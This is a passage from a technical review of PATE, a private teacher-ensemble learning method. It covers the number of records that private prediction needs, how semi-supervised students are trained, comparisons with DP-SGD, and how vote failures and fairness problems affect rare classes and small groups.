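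If the user chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, the sequence isn't fixed in advance and the counting argument fails. Yan solves this case only for halfspaces, which are classifiers that divide a d-dimensional space with a flat boundary. Each hard query confines the candidate classifiers to a flat slice with at least one fewer dimension, so there can be at most d + 1 hard queries.

### How many records private prediction needs

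Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, defined the general problem. A service holds private records and answers queries without releasing a model, and the whole exchange of queries and answers must satisfy differential privacy. They focused on answering a single query. In that case, splitting the data and voting requires a number of records that grows as d/(εα), up to logarithmic factors, where α is the acceptable error rate. They also proved that no method can do substantially better on every problem. Both results assume that some classifier in the class is always right.

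An ensemble vote is therefore close to the best possible method for one label, and it can need far fewer records than private training. Private training with δ = 0 needs more records to learn a cut-off point on a line as the number of possible points grows, and it is impossible on an infinite line. Dwork and Feldman give a prediction method for this task that does not use voting and needs 12·ln(2/α)/(αε) records, however many points there are. At ε = 0.1, about 3,600 records are enough for an error of about 11%.

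Standard composition raises the number of records needed to about d·√m for m queries, which makes private prediction a poor substitute for a private model when there are many queries. In experiments, *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) found that training with noise was often the better way to make private predictions. Of the methods it tested, only splitting and voting works with any kind of model, including decision trees.

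Later work reduced the growth with m by assuming that the queries come from the same distribution as the records, so that the service can learn from them. *Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model* (2019) obtained a bound that does not depend on m in this way. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) also protects the queries themselves. In each round, an ensemble answers queries through BetweenThresholds. The method then relabels those queries to fit a single classifier and trains the next ensemble on them. With n records, a round can answer about (n/d)² queries, so the training set grows from round to round only if n is larger than about d².

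Naor and colleagues also proved that a service must learn from its queries to keep answering them forever. A predictor that relied only on its original records would yield a private model trained on the same number of records, so it would need at least as many records as private training does.

Yan compares the number of labelled records each approach needs, omitting constants and, in the newer results, logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, except in the last row, where it is the dimension of the space.

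| How the queries arrive | Labelled records needed for m queries |
|---|---|
| One at a time, with no further assumption | d·√m |
| All known in advance | d·log m |
| Drawn from the same distribution as the records | d^1.5, for any m |
| As above, with the queries also protected | d², for any m |
| Fixed in advance but revealed one at a time (Yan) | d^3.5 · log^3.5 m |
| Each chosen after earlier answers, halfspaces only (Yan) | d^5.5 · log m |

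A power of log m eventually grows more slowly than √m, but the higher powers of d delay the benefit. Ignoring constants, Yan's bound for queries fixed in advance falls below d·√m only after about two billion queries when d = 1, and after about 10¹⁶ when d = 10. For halfspaces in ten dimensions, the bound for queries chosen after earlier answers does so after just under a trillion queries. Yan lists the dependence on d as an open problem. That dependence would have to improve a great deal for the bounds to help with deep networks, whose VC dimension grows at least in proportion to their number of weights.

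PATE's setting is easier than the one Yan studies because the owner has all the public inputs before the first vote, so the second row of the table applies, and a student needs hundreds or thousands of labels instead of billions. For that many labels, the noisy check of 2018 remains the practical choice.

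## Training the student on few labels

Even an ensemble that skips hard queries would run out of privacy budget if it answered public queries directly. With Gaussian noise of σ = 40, the data-independent ε is 1.76 for 100 answers and about 23 for 10,000. Training a student model avoids this problem because ε stops growing once the student has its labels.

Wahdany and colleagues compared a student with a noisy vote that answered every test query directly, using five small tabular datasets at ε = 10. The student averaged about 64% balanced accuracy, and the vote averaged 61%. The gap is small, but the vote must stop answering queries once its privacy budget is used up, while the student can continue.

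A few hundred labels are far too few to train a neural network in the ordinary way, so PATE students use semi-supervised learning, which trains on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. The unlabelled inputs are public and never reach the teachers, so they add nothing to ε.

### The first students

For their 2016 image students, Papernot and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of models that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake images, and the discriminator tries to tell the fakes from real ones. In the semi-supervised version, which Tim Salimans and colleagues had developed, the discriminator is also the classifier. For a task with k classes it has k + 1 possible answers, and its target depends on the image:

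- For a real image with a label from the teachers, the target is that label.
- For a real image without a label, any of the k classes will do.
- For a generated image, the target is the extra class.

The discriminator learns from every public image what real digits look like, and needs the teachers' labels mainly to learn which digit is which. Papernot and colleagues had no theory to explain why this works so well.

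The MNIST student had 9,000 images from the test set, of which the teachers labelled 100, 500 or 1,000. The team measured its accuracy on the other 1,000 test images. The SVHN student had 10,000 images, and the team tested it on 16,032 others.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy of the noisy vote | Student | One model trained on all the private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 93.18% | 98.00% | 99.18% |
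| MNIST | 1,000 | 93.18% | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 87.79% | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 87.79% | 90.66% | 92.80% |

On MNIST, 900 extra labels raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points while ε rose from 2.04 to 8.03, so a data owner would stop at 100 labels. On SVHN, whose photographs vary much more than MNIST's scanned digits, doubling the labels cut the error rate almost in half.

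For the two tabular datasets, the students were random forests (collections of decision trees) trained only on their 500 labelled rows. On Adult, the census data, the student reached 83% accuracy, compared with 85% without privacy. On Diabetes, the hospital records, it reached 93.94%, compared with 93.81% without privacy. That is a difference of about eight of the 6,352 test records, so the two models performed equally well.

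### Why a student can beat its labels

On average, about seven of the 100 MNIST labels would have been wrong, yet the student trained on them misclassified only 2% of new images. Papernot and colleagues report that their students outperformed the teachers' vote with or without noise. On SVHN, this is true only of the student trained on 1,000 labels. The student trained on 500 was five percentage points less accurate than the noisy vote.

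Suppose the student has already learned from unlabelled images to sort digits into ten groups, and ten labelled images fall into each group. The student gives every image in a group the label that most of its labelled images have, so a few wrong labels don't change the result. If each label is wrong independently with probability 7%, the chance that at least half the labels in a group are wrong is about one in 3,000.

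This averaging doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern. If the teachers read every 7 with a crossbar as a 2, all those images are labeled "2" and the student learns the mistake. More labels would only reinforce it. A wrong majority among the teachers is sometimes harmless, however. If they misread one blurred 3 as an 8 and another as a 5, the student can average out the errors because they look random. This may be how students could be more accurate than even the noise-free vote.

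The grouping argument understates the effect of heavy noise. *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022) reports results for the original type of student, trained on 3,000 SVHN labels voted on by the teachers from 2016. The student's accuracy was 91.7% at ε = 4.93 but only 80.5% at ε = 3.96, where the vote had more noise. According to the grouping argument, 300 labels per class should have been enough for random errors to average out at either noise level. But real students don't sort images into perfect groups, and a large network can memorise wrong labels.

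Methods for training on unreliable labels recovered the lost accuracy. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks together, and each learns from the examples that the other selects because they appear to be correctly labelled. Co-teaching alone raised the accuracy at ε = 3.96 to 86.1%, and the full method, PATE++, raised it to 91.5%. PATE++ reached 93.7% at ε = 4.93. An owner who wants a low ε should therefore try such training before querying the teachers for more labels.

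### Two ideas that the 2016 team dropped

In distillation, a student learns from all of the teacher's class probabilities, which contain more information than the top class alone. Papernot and colleagues compared students trained with 50 SVHN teachers and no noise. Students that learned from the vote shares were more accurate than students that learned from the winning class, but the team judged the gain too small to justify revealing the whole distribution. Revealing it adds to the privacy loss mainly under data-dependent accounting.

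**Choosing which images to label.** The team also tried three forms of active learning. All these students trained only on labelled images, without a GAN.

1. A pair of identical networks compared an unlabelled image with labelled ones, so that a confident match could supply the label for free. The matches were rarely confident enough.
2. Ten classifiers, one per digit, each learned to recognise a single class from 1,700 labels. The team then asked the teachers about roughly 500 images on which these classifiers were unsure. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.5 points compared with the same number of arbitrary labels.
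3. The student itself ranked the unlabelled images by its confidence, and the teachers labelled the least certain ones first. This simplest version gained 4 to 10 points.

Semi-supervised training did better than any of them. The third idea reappeared in changed form in 2018 as the interactive aggregator.

### Better students since 2018

GANs helped less on Glyph, the character dataset with 150 classes, so in 2018 Papernot and colleagues switched to virtual adversarial training (VAT). For each unlabelled image, VAT computes the small change to the pixels that would most alter the student's prediction. It then trains the student to give the same prediction with and without that change.

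The Glyph student had 100,000 unlabelled images and reached 75.5% accuracy with 10,762 labels, against 82.2% for a model trained on the private data. The number of labels was no longer the main limit, since a model trained on 200,000 queries, almost 19 times as many, reached only 77%. The team attributes the remaining gap to rare classes and to mislabelled images in the private data.

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, combined several semi-supervised techniques:

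1. Make two randomly flipped and cropped copies of each unlabelled image, and average the student's predictions for them.
2. Sharpen the average by squaring each probability and rescaling, so that 60% against 40% becomes 69% against 31%. The result is a guessed label.
3. Blend random pairs of images, and their labels in the same proportions, and train on the blends.

With 250 labels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, MixMatch had an error rate of 11%, compared with 36% for VAT. Ordinary training on all 50,000 labels gave about 4%. As a PATE student on SVHN, MixMatch reached 95.21% accuracy at ε = 0.97, while the best student of 2018 reached 91.6% at ε = 4.96. (Berthelot and colleagues attribute the older result to VAT, but the 2018 team used GANs on SVHN.) The voting procedure already existed, so the improvement came mostly from a student that learns more from each label.

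In *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021), Malek, Mironov and colleagues extended semi-supervised learning to the teachers for cases in which only the labels are secret. For instance, an advertising network may know who saw an advertisement, while only the advertiser knows who bought the product. The inputs in the private dataset, without their labels, can then serve as the public data.

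PATE-FM is a version of PATE that trains every model with FixMatch, which uses the model's prediction for a lightly altered image, if confident, as the label for a heavily altered copy. Each teacher gets its own share of the labels but all of the unlabelled inputs. This eases the shortage of data that kept ordinary CIFAR-10 teachers, with 200 labels each, below 50% accuracy. The MixMatch result suggests that adding 50,000 unlabelled images could raise accuracy to close to 90%. PATE-FM protects only the labels, so it would not suit a hospital whose scans are also confidential.

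### Comparison with noisy gradient training

The main alternative to PATE is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Neural networks learn in small steps, each of which follows a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would reduce the error on the training examples. At each step, DP-SGD caps the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the capped gradients. The published model is trained directly on the private data, and no public data is necessary.

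In 2016 PATE had a clear lead over DP-SGD. Its MNIST student reached 98% accuracy at ε = 2.04, whereas the best DP-SGD result was 97% at ε = 8. The table shows later results. Its DP-SGD figures come from Bao and Bindschaedler, who reran many of the methods for their 2025 replication study. "From scratch" means that the network starts from random parameters.

| Task | Method | Public data | ε | Accuracy |
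|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PATE student, 286 labels (2018) | Unlabelled MNIST images | 1.97 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | DP-SGD from scratch | None | 1 | 96.8% |
| MNIST | DP-SGD from scratch | None | 4 | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Student of Private-kNN (2020) | Unlabelled CIFAR-10 images | 2.92 | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD from scratch | None | 4 | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD on handcrafted features | None | 1 | 60.9% |
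| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD, pretrained on computer-generated patterns | None | 1 | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD, pretrained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 1 | 97.8% |

PATE is still slightly ahead on MNIST, although its ε there is data-dependent, whereas DP-SGD's ε holds for any dataset. On CIFAR-10, PATE is far behind. Pretraining on ImageNet brings DP-SGD within half a point of the 98.3% accuracy it reaches without privacy. Even when pretrained on images from random mathematical processes, DP-SGD beats the Private-kNN student at a lower ε, although that student had real CIFAR-10 images to learn from. The study has no SVHN results to compare with the MixMatch student.

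Bao and Bindschaedler tested eleven recent improvements to private training. They reproduced all eleven in the original settings, but only seven kept their full advantage on other datasets, models or values of ε. All eleven use DP-SGD, so the study does not independently check the PATE students.

Its findings on randomness still matter for PATE. In 500 runs of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 that differed only in their random seeds, accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%. At ε = 1, picking the best three of ten runs made a method appear better than itself in about 40% of trials under the common test of comparing means and standard deviations. The 2016 and 2018 PATE papers give a single accuracy for each student, so a lead of about one point, such as 91.6% over 90.7% on SVHN, is weak evidence that one method is better.

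Pretraining helps DP-SGD less when the private data looks unlike the public images. On ISIC 2018, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the best private fine-tuning strategy in the study reached 72.5%, compared with 90.6% without privacy. In *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies and found that strict privacy often caused severe losses on complex or under-represented kinds of medical data. They also cite a comparison in which GANs trained through PATE often did better than those trained with DP-SGD, provided the owner could split the data effectively.

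PATE therefore makes most sense for a data owner with many private records, plenty of unlabelled inputs from the same source, and no suitable pretrained model. It is also the natural choice for decision trees and other models that aren't trained with gradients.

### When the public data differs

Papernot and colleagues argued in 2016 that the need for public inputs would not restrict PATE much, because public collections of text, images and medical data exist. But they never tested their students with such a collection, and in both 2016 and 2018 their public images came from the same benchmarks as the private ones. *Fine-grained Private Knowledge Distillation* (2022) also took both from the same benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, it treated 30,000 training images as public and 29,000 as private.

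These student accuracies are therefore best cases. A hospital is unlikely to find thousands of public scans from its own machines and mix of patients. The survey *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* cites Luo and colleagues, who in 2021 called the assumption of ample public data unrealistic for many vision tasks. Bao and Bindschaedler describe a dilemma that also applies to pretraining data. As the public data resembles the private data more closely, the model improves, but it becomes harder to believe that the public data isn't sensitive.

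A poor match between the student's training inputs and those its users send makes the student less accurate, but doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which holds for any input. The teachers are also likely to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so each label would use more of the privacy budget or the confident aggregator would withhold it.

TabPATE, the method of Wahdany and colleagues, dispenses with public records altogether. It works on tables, where each column has a known type and a limited range:

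1. Split the private rows among the teachers, which are all copies of the frozen TabPFN model.
2. Invent unlabelled rows. The simplest version draws every column at random from its permitted range, which reveals nothing about the private rows. A second version spends part of ε on noisy totals for each column, works out the column's average and spread, and draws values from those.
3. Label the invented rows with the confident aggregator.
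4. Give the labelled rows to a fresh copy of TabPFN as its input. This copy is the student, and it needs no training.

The ranges in the second step have to come from public knowledge. If the owner took them from the private table, the largest income or the oldest patient's age would leak.

Wahdany and colleagues compared both versions with PromptPATE, an earlier method that labels real public rows. They gave PromptPATE 30% of the training rows, without labels, as a substitute for public data. The table shows balanced accuracy at ε = 10.

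| Table | No privacy | Real rows (PromptPATE) | Rows from column ranges | Rows from noisy averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 65.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Credit-G | 67.2% | 54.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Diabetes | 72.7% | 63.6% | 75.7% | 63.8% |
| Phoneme | 88.0% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 67.4% |
| Wilt | 89.4% | 89.7% | 62.7% | 88.4% |

Random rows did about as well as real ones or better on three of the five tables. They failed on Wilt, where one class is rare and random values seldom resemble the real records. Using noisy averages to move the random rows closer to the real ones recovered almost all of the loss on Wilt but gave worse results on the other four tables. Wahdany and colleagues rank TabPATE above PromptPATE on average, but their results for the separate tables average about 68% for PromptPATE and 64% for TabPATE.

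Accuracy falls more when the teachers predict numbers instead of classes. Their predictions are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the mechanism releases the average plus Gaussian noise. One record can move the average of K teachers by at most 1/K. Error is measured as the typical error divided by the spread of the true values, so always guessing the mean scores about 1.

Across eight tables, the average error was 0.41 without privacy, 0.61 with real public rows, 0.76 with rows invented from noisy averages, and 0.81 with rows invented from column ranges. On Ames Housing, a table of house prices, both kinds of invented rows had an error of 0.95, hardly better than always guessing the mean price, while real rows had an error of 0.56.

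## Recognising tasks and groups on which the vote fails

A student can receive a wrong label because noise overturns a narrow vote, or because most teachers choose the wrong class and the noise leaves their choice in place. Narrow votes raise the data-dependent ε, so the owner can see them in the privacy accounting. A wrong majority with a wide margin uses almost no privacy budget and often passes the check for agreement, so the owner can find it only by comparing the vote with known labels.

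### A wrong majority with a wide margin

Suppose a task has two classes and each teacher learns one of three classifiers, A, B or C. All three are right on 40% of inputs. The other 60% consists of three groups of 20% each. A and B are wrong on the first group, A and C on the second, and B and C on the third. Each classifier is therefore wrong on 40% of all inputs, so if 300 teachers are trained on random parts of the data, about 100 will learn each one.

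On every input in the three groups, 200 teachers vote for the wrong class and 100 for the right one. The majority is wrong on 60% of all inputs, a higher error rate than that of any individual classifier. The wrong class wins by 100 votes, so Laplace noise of scale 20 changes the result only 1.2% of the time. At order 8, the data-dependent bound on the privacy-loss moment for each of these labels is about 0.024, a fifteenth of the data-independent bound of 0.36.

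This is a variant of an example in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning*. The original has four equally common inputs and three classifiers. Each classifier is wrong on half of the inputs, and their majority vote is wrong on three quarters of them.

Voting does better than any single classifier if we change the example slightly, so that A, B and C are each wrong on a separate 20% of inputs. At least two thirds of the teachers are then right on every input.

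| | Errors overlap in pairs | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each classifier | 40% | 20% |
| Inputs with a unanimous vote | 40% | 40% |
| Inputs with a 200–100 vote | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate of the vote without noise | 60% | 0% |
| Student limited to A, B or C | 40% | 20% |
| Student that can copy any labelling | 60% | 0% |

The vote counts are identical in the two cases, so no statistic computed from margins can tell them apart.

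The last two rows show that the choice of student also matters. With overlapping errors, each of the three classifiers matches 80% of the majority's labels, so a student that has to pick one of them does no worse than a teacher. A flexible student, such as a deep network, can fit the majority's labels exactly and copies all its mistakes, but it is the better student when voting helps.

The confident aggregator only partly solves the problem. With the proportions of the 2018 MNIST settings (a threshold of 80% of the number of teachers and noise with a standard deviation of 60%), it passes 63% of the unanimous votes and 41% of the 200–100 votes. When the teachers' errors overlap, half of the labels the student receives are still wrong.

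This failure can occur even when the classifiers aren't exactly tied. Suppose A is wrong on 39% of inputs and the others on 40%, and each of the 300 teachers has 240 records. On a teacher's records, A should make about 2.4 fewer mistakes than each of the others, but chance shifts the difference by about 10. Only about 43% of teachers would choose A, and the majority would still be wrong on almost 60% of inputs. Over all 72,000 records, A should make 720 fewer mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 170, so one model trained on all of them would almost always choose A. Splitting the data can therefore create a wrong majority on a task that a single model handles better.

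Independent errors are the most favourable case for voting. If each of n teachers has an error rate of at most 0.5 − ξ on every input, and they err independently, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2nξ²). For 250 teachers that are each wrong 40% of the time, the bound is 0.7%. But the average margin is only 50 votes, so Laplace noise of scale 20 would flip about 9% of the labels. With a thousand equally accurate teachers, the average margin would be 200 votes and the same noise would flip almost no labels.

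### When voting is certain to learn

In theory, whether voting works depends on whether good teachers have to agree with one another. They do if some classifier in the family they choose from is always right, because every teacher with enough data comes close to that classifier and so to the other teachers.

Real labels are rarely so clean. For each input x in a two-class task, let r(x) be the probability that its label is 1. When r(x) is 0.5, the label is a coin toss. The Tsybakov noise condition limits the share of inputs that are close to a coin toss. For some constant C and every distance t,

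Pr(|r(x) − 0.5| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^(τ/(1−τ)).

The formula in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* has |r(x)| instead of |r(x) − 0.5|, which is probably a misprint. At τ = 0 the condition allows any number of near-random labels. At τ = 1 it requires r(x) to be at least some fixed distance from 0.5 on every input. Labels that are wrong 40% of the time on every input still satisfy the condition with τ = 1, because r(x) is always 0.1 away from 0.5.

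Suppose a teacher has 240 records that look alike, and each has a 60% chance of being labelled 1. The observed share of 1s has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so more than 99.9% of the time the teacher finds that 1 is the more common label. Nearly all the teachers therefore vote for 1, although that choice matches only 60% of the recorded labels. The vote depends on the teachers agreeing on the best available answer, which they can do even when the records are noisy.

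The proof also assumes that the best possible classifier belongs to the family that the teachers choose from. Together, the two assumptions imply that any classifier with nearly the lowest error rate gives the same answers as the best one on most inputs. The three-classifier example violates the second assumption. Its labels contain no noise, but no classifier in the family is right everywhere, and A and B disagree on 40% of inputs despite having equal error rates.

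Under both assumptions, the student's error approaches that of the best classifier as the data grows. For an error at most α above the best, the stability-based vote of Bassily and colleagues needs a number of private records that grows as

d^1.5 / (ε · α^((2−τ)/τ)),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension. At τ = 1 and α = 5%, the last factor multiplies the requirement by 20. At τ = 0.5, it multiplies it by 8,000, so a task with more near-random labels can need 400 times as many records. The number of public inputs grows only as d/α in both cases.

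Earlier theory for imperfect classifiers gave a much weaker bound on the student's error, 13 times that of the best classifier. This bound is no better than a coin toss once the best classifier's error exceeds 3.8%. On SVHN, a model trained directly on the private data has an error of 7.2%, yet the 2018 student came within 1.2 points of it. The new result explains how PATE can do well on such tasks.

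Without these assumptions, no such guarantee holds in general. The study instead compares the student with the majority of an unlimited number of teachers, each trained on a part of the same size. If most inputs have a wide expected margin, the noisy vote nearly always returns that majority's label, though the label may be wrong.

### Separating the two failures in an experiment

Comparing a student trained on noisy votes with one trained on noise-free votes separates the two failures. The same study made this comparison on three two-class datasets, using linear models and about 100 private records per teacher. The table shows the students' average accuracy over 30 random splits of the data.

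| Dataset | Teachers | No noise | ε = 2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 65 | 97.7% | 89.7% | 64.2% |
| real-sim | 578 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 63.6% |
| a9a | 391 | 55.6% | 51.8% | 50.4% |

On mushroom and real-sim, the noise causes most of the accuracy loss at ε = 0.5. More teachers, fewer labels or a larger ε could recover much of it. On a9a, a version of the Adult census table, removing the noise barely helps. The task is learnable, since Papernot and colleagues' students reached about 83% accuracy on Adult. The study also finds that linear classifiers trained on Adult agree strongly on most inputs, so a strong majority for the wrong label is a plausible cause. The paper doesn't report the vote's own accuracy, however, so the linear student could also be partly responsible.

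The study also let the student choose which inputs to have labelled, up to 30% of the pool. With fewer labels, each one needs less noise. This raised accuracy from 63.6% to 73.9% on real-sim at ε = 0.5, and from 51.8% to 55.4% on a9a at ε = 2, almost the noise-free level. Better use of the privacy budget can't make a student much more accurate than the teachers' votes allow.

### Sources of narrow margins

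At the same margin, a vote is more likely to fail when there are many classes, because each rival class gets its own noise draw and the flip bound adds up over all of them. Suppose 250 teachers vote on an input with 150 possible classes. The right class gets 101 votes and each of the other 149 classes gets one, so the margin is 100 votes. With Gaussian noise of σ = 40, the right class wins only about 45% of the time. With two classes and the same margin, it would win 96% of the time. An owner who adds classes to a task, for instance by dividing one diagnosis into several subtypes, therefore needs a wider margin even if the teachers remain equally accurate.

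Systematic labelling mistakes in the private data can make the wrong class win the vote. If most of the capital O's in a font collection are labelled "zero", for example, nearly every teacher learns to call them zeros, and the wrong class wins by a wide margin. Random labelling mistakes narrow the margin a little but seldom change the winner.

Glyph, with its 150 classes, combines all these difficulties. Its confident student scored about seven points lower than a model trained directly on the private data, and extra labels would have recovered only about one and a half of those points. Papernot and colleagues attribute the rest to rare classes and mislabelled images, but they did not measure the two effects separately. Mislabelling also lowers every model's score. If a tenth of the test images have wrong labels, even a perfect classifier scores only about 90%.

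**Rare classes.** Splitting the data can leave most teachers with no examples of a rare class. Suppose 100 of a hospital network's patients have a rare disease, and the network divides its records at random among 250 teachers. About 168 teachers receive no such patient, so at most about 82 can learn to recognise the disease, and it will almost always lose the vote even without noise. With 25 teachers, nearly all would get a few cases, but noise of scale 20 would overturn even a unanimous vote 23% of the time when there are only two classes.

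No voting rule removes this conflict entirely, because differential privacy limits how much a few records can influence the result. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) cites a proof by Sanyal and colleagues that private learning can't be highly accurate for minority groups when the data has many rare subpopulations.

**Correlated errors.** Teachers with the same design tend to fail on the same inputs. If each of n teachers is right with probability a, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of

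√( a(1 − a) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) ).

Adding teachers shrinks only the second term. Suppose the teachers are 70% accurate on a two-class task. If their errors are independent, the majority of 250 teachers is practically never wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the majority is wrong on about 9% of inputs, assuming the share of correct votes follows a bell curve, and still on about 8% with 5,000 teachers. Some of these errors have narrow margins and others wide ones, so correlation contributes to both failures. Training teachers of different designs may reduce the correlation.

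### Unequal accuracy between groups

A high average accuracy can hide a group of people for whom the vote works badly. Tran and Fioretto measure the damage from noise to each group as excess risk, the expected loss of the student trained on noisy votes minus the loss of one trained on the same ensemble's noise-free votes. They measure unfairness as the largest difference in excess risk between two groups.

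Excess risk measures how much worse a model does on a group because of the noise, so it can be unequal even when accuracy is equal. If two groups score 90% and 80% without noise, and both score 70% with it, the private model is fair by the usual standard of equal accuracy. It is unfair by excess risk, because the noise lowered one group's accuracy by 20 points and the other's by 10. Excess risk also does not count errors that the teachers make before the noise is added, so a group for which the teachers are confidently wrong has almost no excess risk.

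For a student that uses logistic regression, the paper bounds the expected distance between the student's parameters with and without noise by

(1/(mλ)) · Σ p(x)·‖x‖,

where the sum runs over the m public inputs. Here p(x) is the flip probability, ‖x‖ is the size of the input as a list of numbers, and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the student's parameters small. The experiments rescale every column to an average of zero, so a large ‖x‖ means a person whose values are far from average. Such people also lose more accuracy from the same shift in the parameters. A group can thus suffer because its members are unusual or lie near the boundary between classes, even if it isn't small.

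A related bound, on the average squared distance, wrongly uses p(x)² because its proof replaces the average of a square with the square of an average. The valid version uses p(x), which is ten times as large when the flip probability is 10%.

The experiments cover four tabular datasets and a set of face photographs, with groups defined by race, sex or age depending on the dataset. Each student trained on 200 public inputs, and results were averaged over 100 runs. The experiments on ensemble size used σ = 50. With that much noise, a unanimous vote of 20 teachers on two classes flips 39% of the time, and a unanimous vote of 150 flips 1.7%. Adding teachers reduced the average flip probability on every dataset and narrowed the difference in excess risk between groups.

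*A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, the earlier version of the study, reports that very large ensembles also made the students less accurate. An owner who looked only at excess risk could therefore keep adding teachers until the model was equally poor for everyone.

### Comparison with noisy gradient training

In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) made the digit 8 rare in the training data and measured accuracy on it. On MNIST they kept 500 images of the 8 and 5,000 of each other digit, and on SVHN 2,500 of the 8 and up to 5,000 of each other digit. They trained PATE with 50 teachers and compared it with DP-SGD at the same values of ε, over five runs.

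On MNIST, PATE was about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the rare digit. Both methods were less accurate on that digit than on the others, but the gap was much smaller for PATE. This advantage didn't carry over to SVHN, a harder dataset. Both methods scored below 5% on the 8 there, worse than random guessing, even though the 8 was still half as common as the other digits.

Uniyal and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD's noise drowns out the weak signal from a rare class at every training step, while PATE's teachers train without noise. The results fit this explanation, since DP-SGD's accuracy on the digit 8 depended on ε, but PATE's hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 15 on MNIST. PATE's remaining errors on the 8 therefore came mostly from the teachers, and a larger privacy budget would not have removed them. The comparison also favours PATE because its student had public images that DP-SGD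 did not use.

Among ensembles of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 250 teachers, the one with 10 did best. Accuracy on the digit 8 fell to nearly zero with 250 teachers on MNIST and with 100 on SVHN. With 250 teachers, each MNIST teacher has an average of two 8s, and a random split leaves about 34 teachers with none.

Tran and Fioretto found that more teachers reduce unfairness, which seems to contradict these results because the two studies measure different things. More teachers reduce the damage from noise, which excess risk measures, but they also leave each teacher with fewer examples of a rare class, which lowers accuracy on that class even without noise. An owner needs both measurements to choose the number of teachers.

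### Soft labels and fair teachers

Tran and Fioretto propose giving the student the noisy vote shares, or soft labels, instead of the winning class, or hard label. Suppose 76 of 150 teachers vote for one class and 74 for the other. Noise with σ = 50 flips the hard label 49% of the time, which changes the student's target completely. The vote shares before noise are 0.507 and 0.493, and noise shifts each by about 0.33 (σ divided by the number of teachers).

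Soft labels are worse than hard labels on clear votes. If all 150 teachers agree, the hard label is wrong only 1.7% of the time, while the soft label still has an error of about 0.33. Measured against their noise-free values, soft labels have a lower root-mean-square error than hard labels only when the margin is below about 86 votes, so they should mainly help groups whose votes are close.

In the experiments, soft labels narrowed the difference in excess risk between groups, with accuracy at least as good as that of hard labels. The paper gives these results only as plots, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The method doesn't require information about who belongs to which group. For 200 labels at σ = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the data-independent total ε is about 2 for either kind of label, but a data-dependent analysis gives a higher ε for soft labels than for hard ones.

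*SF-PATE* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) instead builds fairness into the training. In one version, every teacher trains under a constraint that limits the difference between groups, and the student learns from the teachers' noisy vote. In the other, the teachers vote on which group each person belongs to, and the student trains on known labels under a fairness constraint that uses those noisy group labels. Both versions were usually more accurate and fairer than two earlier private methods, and on average their accuracy was within 2% of non-private models' accuracy.

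Fair teachers need enough records from every group, which is difficult when a group is small. The second version avoids that problem, but its guarantee is also weak for small groups. Suppose the student's unfairness is at most α when measured with the noisy group labels, and those labels differ from the true ones by a probability of at most η for any person. The true unfairness is then at most

α + η / (s − η),

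where s is the smallest group's share of the population. For α = 0.05 and η = 0.02, the limit is 0.09 if the smallest group is half the population and 0.30 if it is a tenth. The paper's formal privacy guarantee also covers mainly the group attribute, so it doesn't replace the protection that ordinary PATE gives to a whole record.

### Whether skipping weak votes removes small groups

Confident-GNMax gives no label when too few teachers agree, so a group can end up with few labels if the teachers often disagree about its members. Tran and Fioretto warn of this sampling bias but do not test it. The probabilities that queries pass the agreement check indicate how large the bias could be.

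Suppose 100 of 1,000 public inputs come from a small group. The leading class gets 125 of 250 votes on each of these inputs and all 250 on each of the others. With the 2018 MNIST settings (threshold T = 200, noise σ1 = 150), about 31 of the group's inputs and 568 of the others pass the noisy threshold check, so the group supplies 10% of the inputs but only about 5% of the labelled ones. With less noise (σ1 = 50), about seven of the group's inputs pass, and its share falls below 1%. The noisier check uses less of the privacy budget and also lets more of the small group's inputs through.

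Skipping inputs also benefits the group, since a label that only half the teachers voted for may well be wrong. The skipped inputs can still serve as unlabelled training data, but the student may then label them using what it has learned from the majority group. The interactive aggregator makes this more likely because it may accept the student's own confident prediction as the label.

An owner who knows which group each public input belongs to can collect more inputs from the small group. In the example, collecting about 205 instead of 100 would bring the group back to 10% of the labels. Each extra check adds to the privacy loss, though, and the extra labels are no more reliable than the group's other labels, so better teachers are a more lasting remedy.

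### What to measure before trusting the vote

The owner should make the following measurements separately for each class and each group, on labelled inputs that no teacher trained on:

1. Count the teachers that have any training examples of the class or group, and the typical number of examples each has. If fewer than half have any, the class will usually lose the vote.
2. Compare the noise-free vote with the average single teacher. A vote that is less accurate than its teachers is a sign of overlapping errors, as in the three-classifier example.
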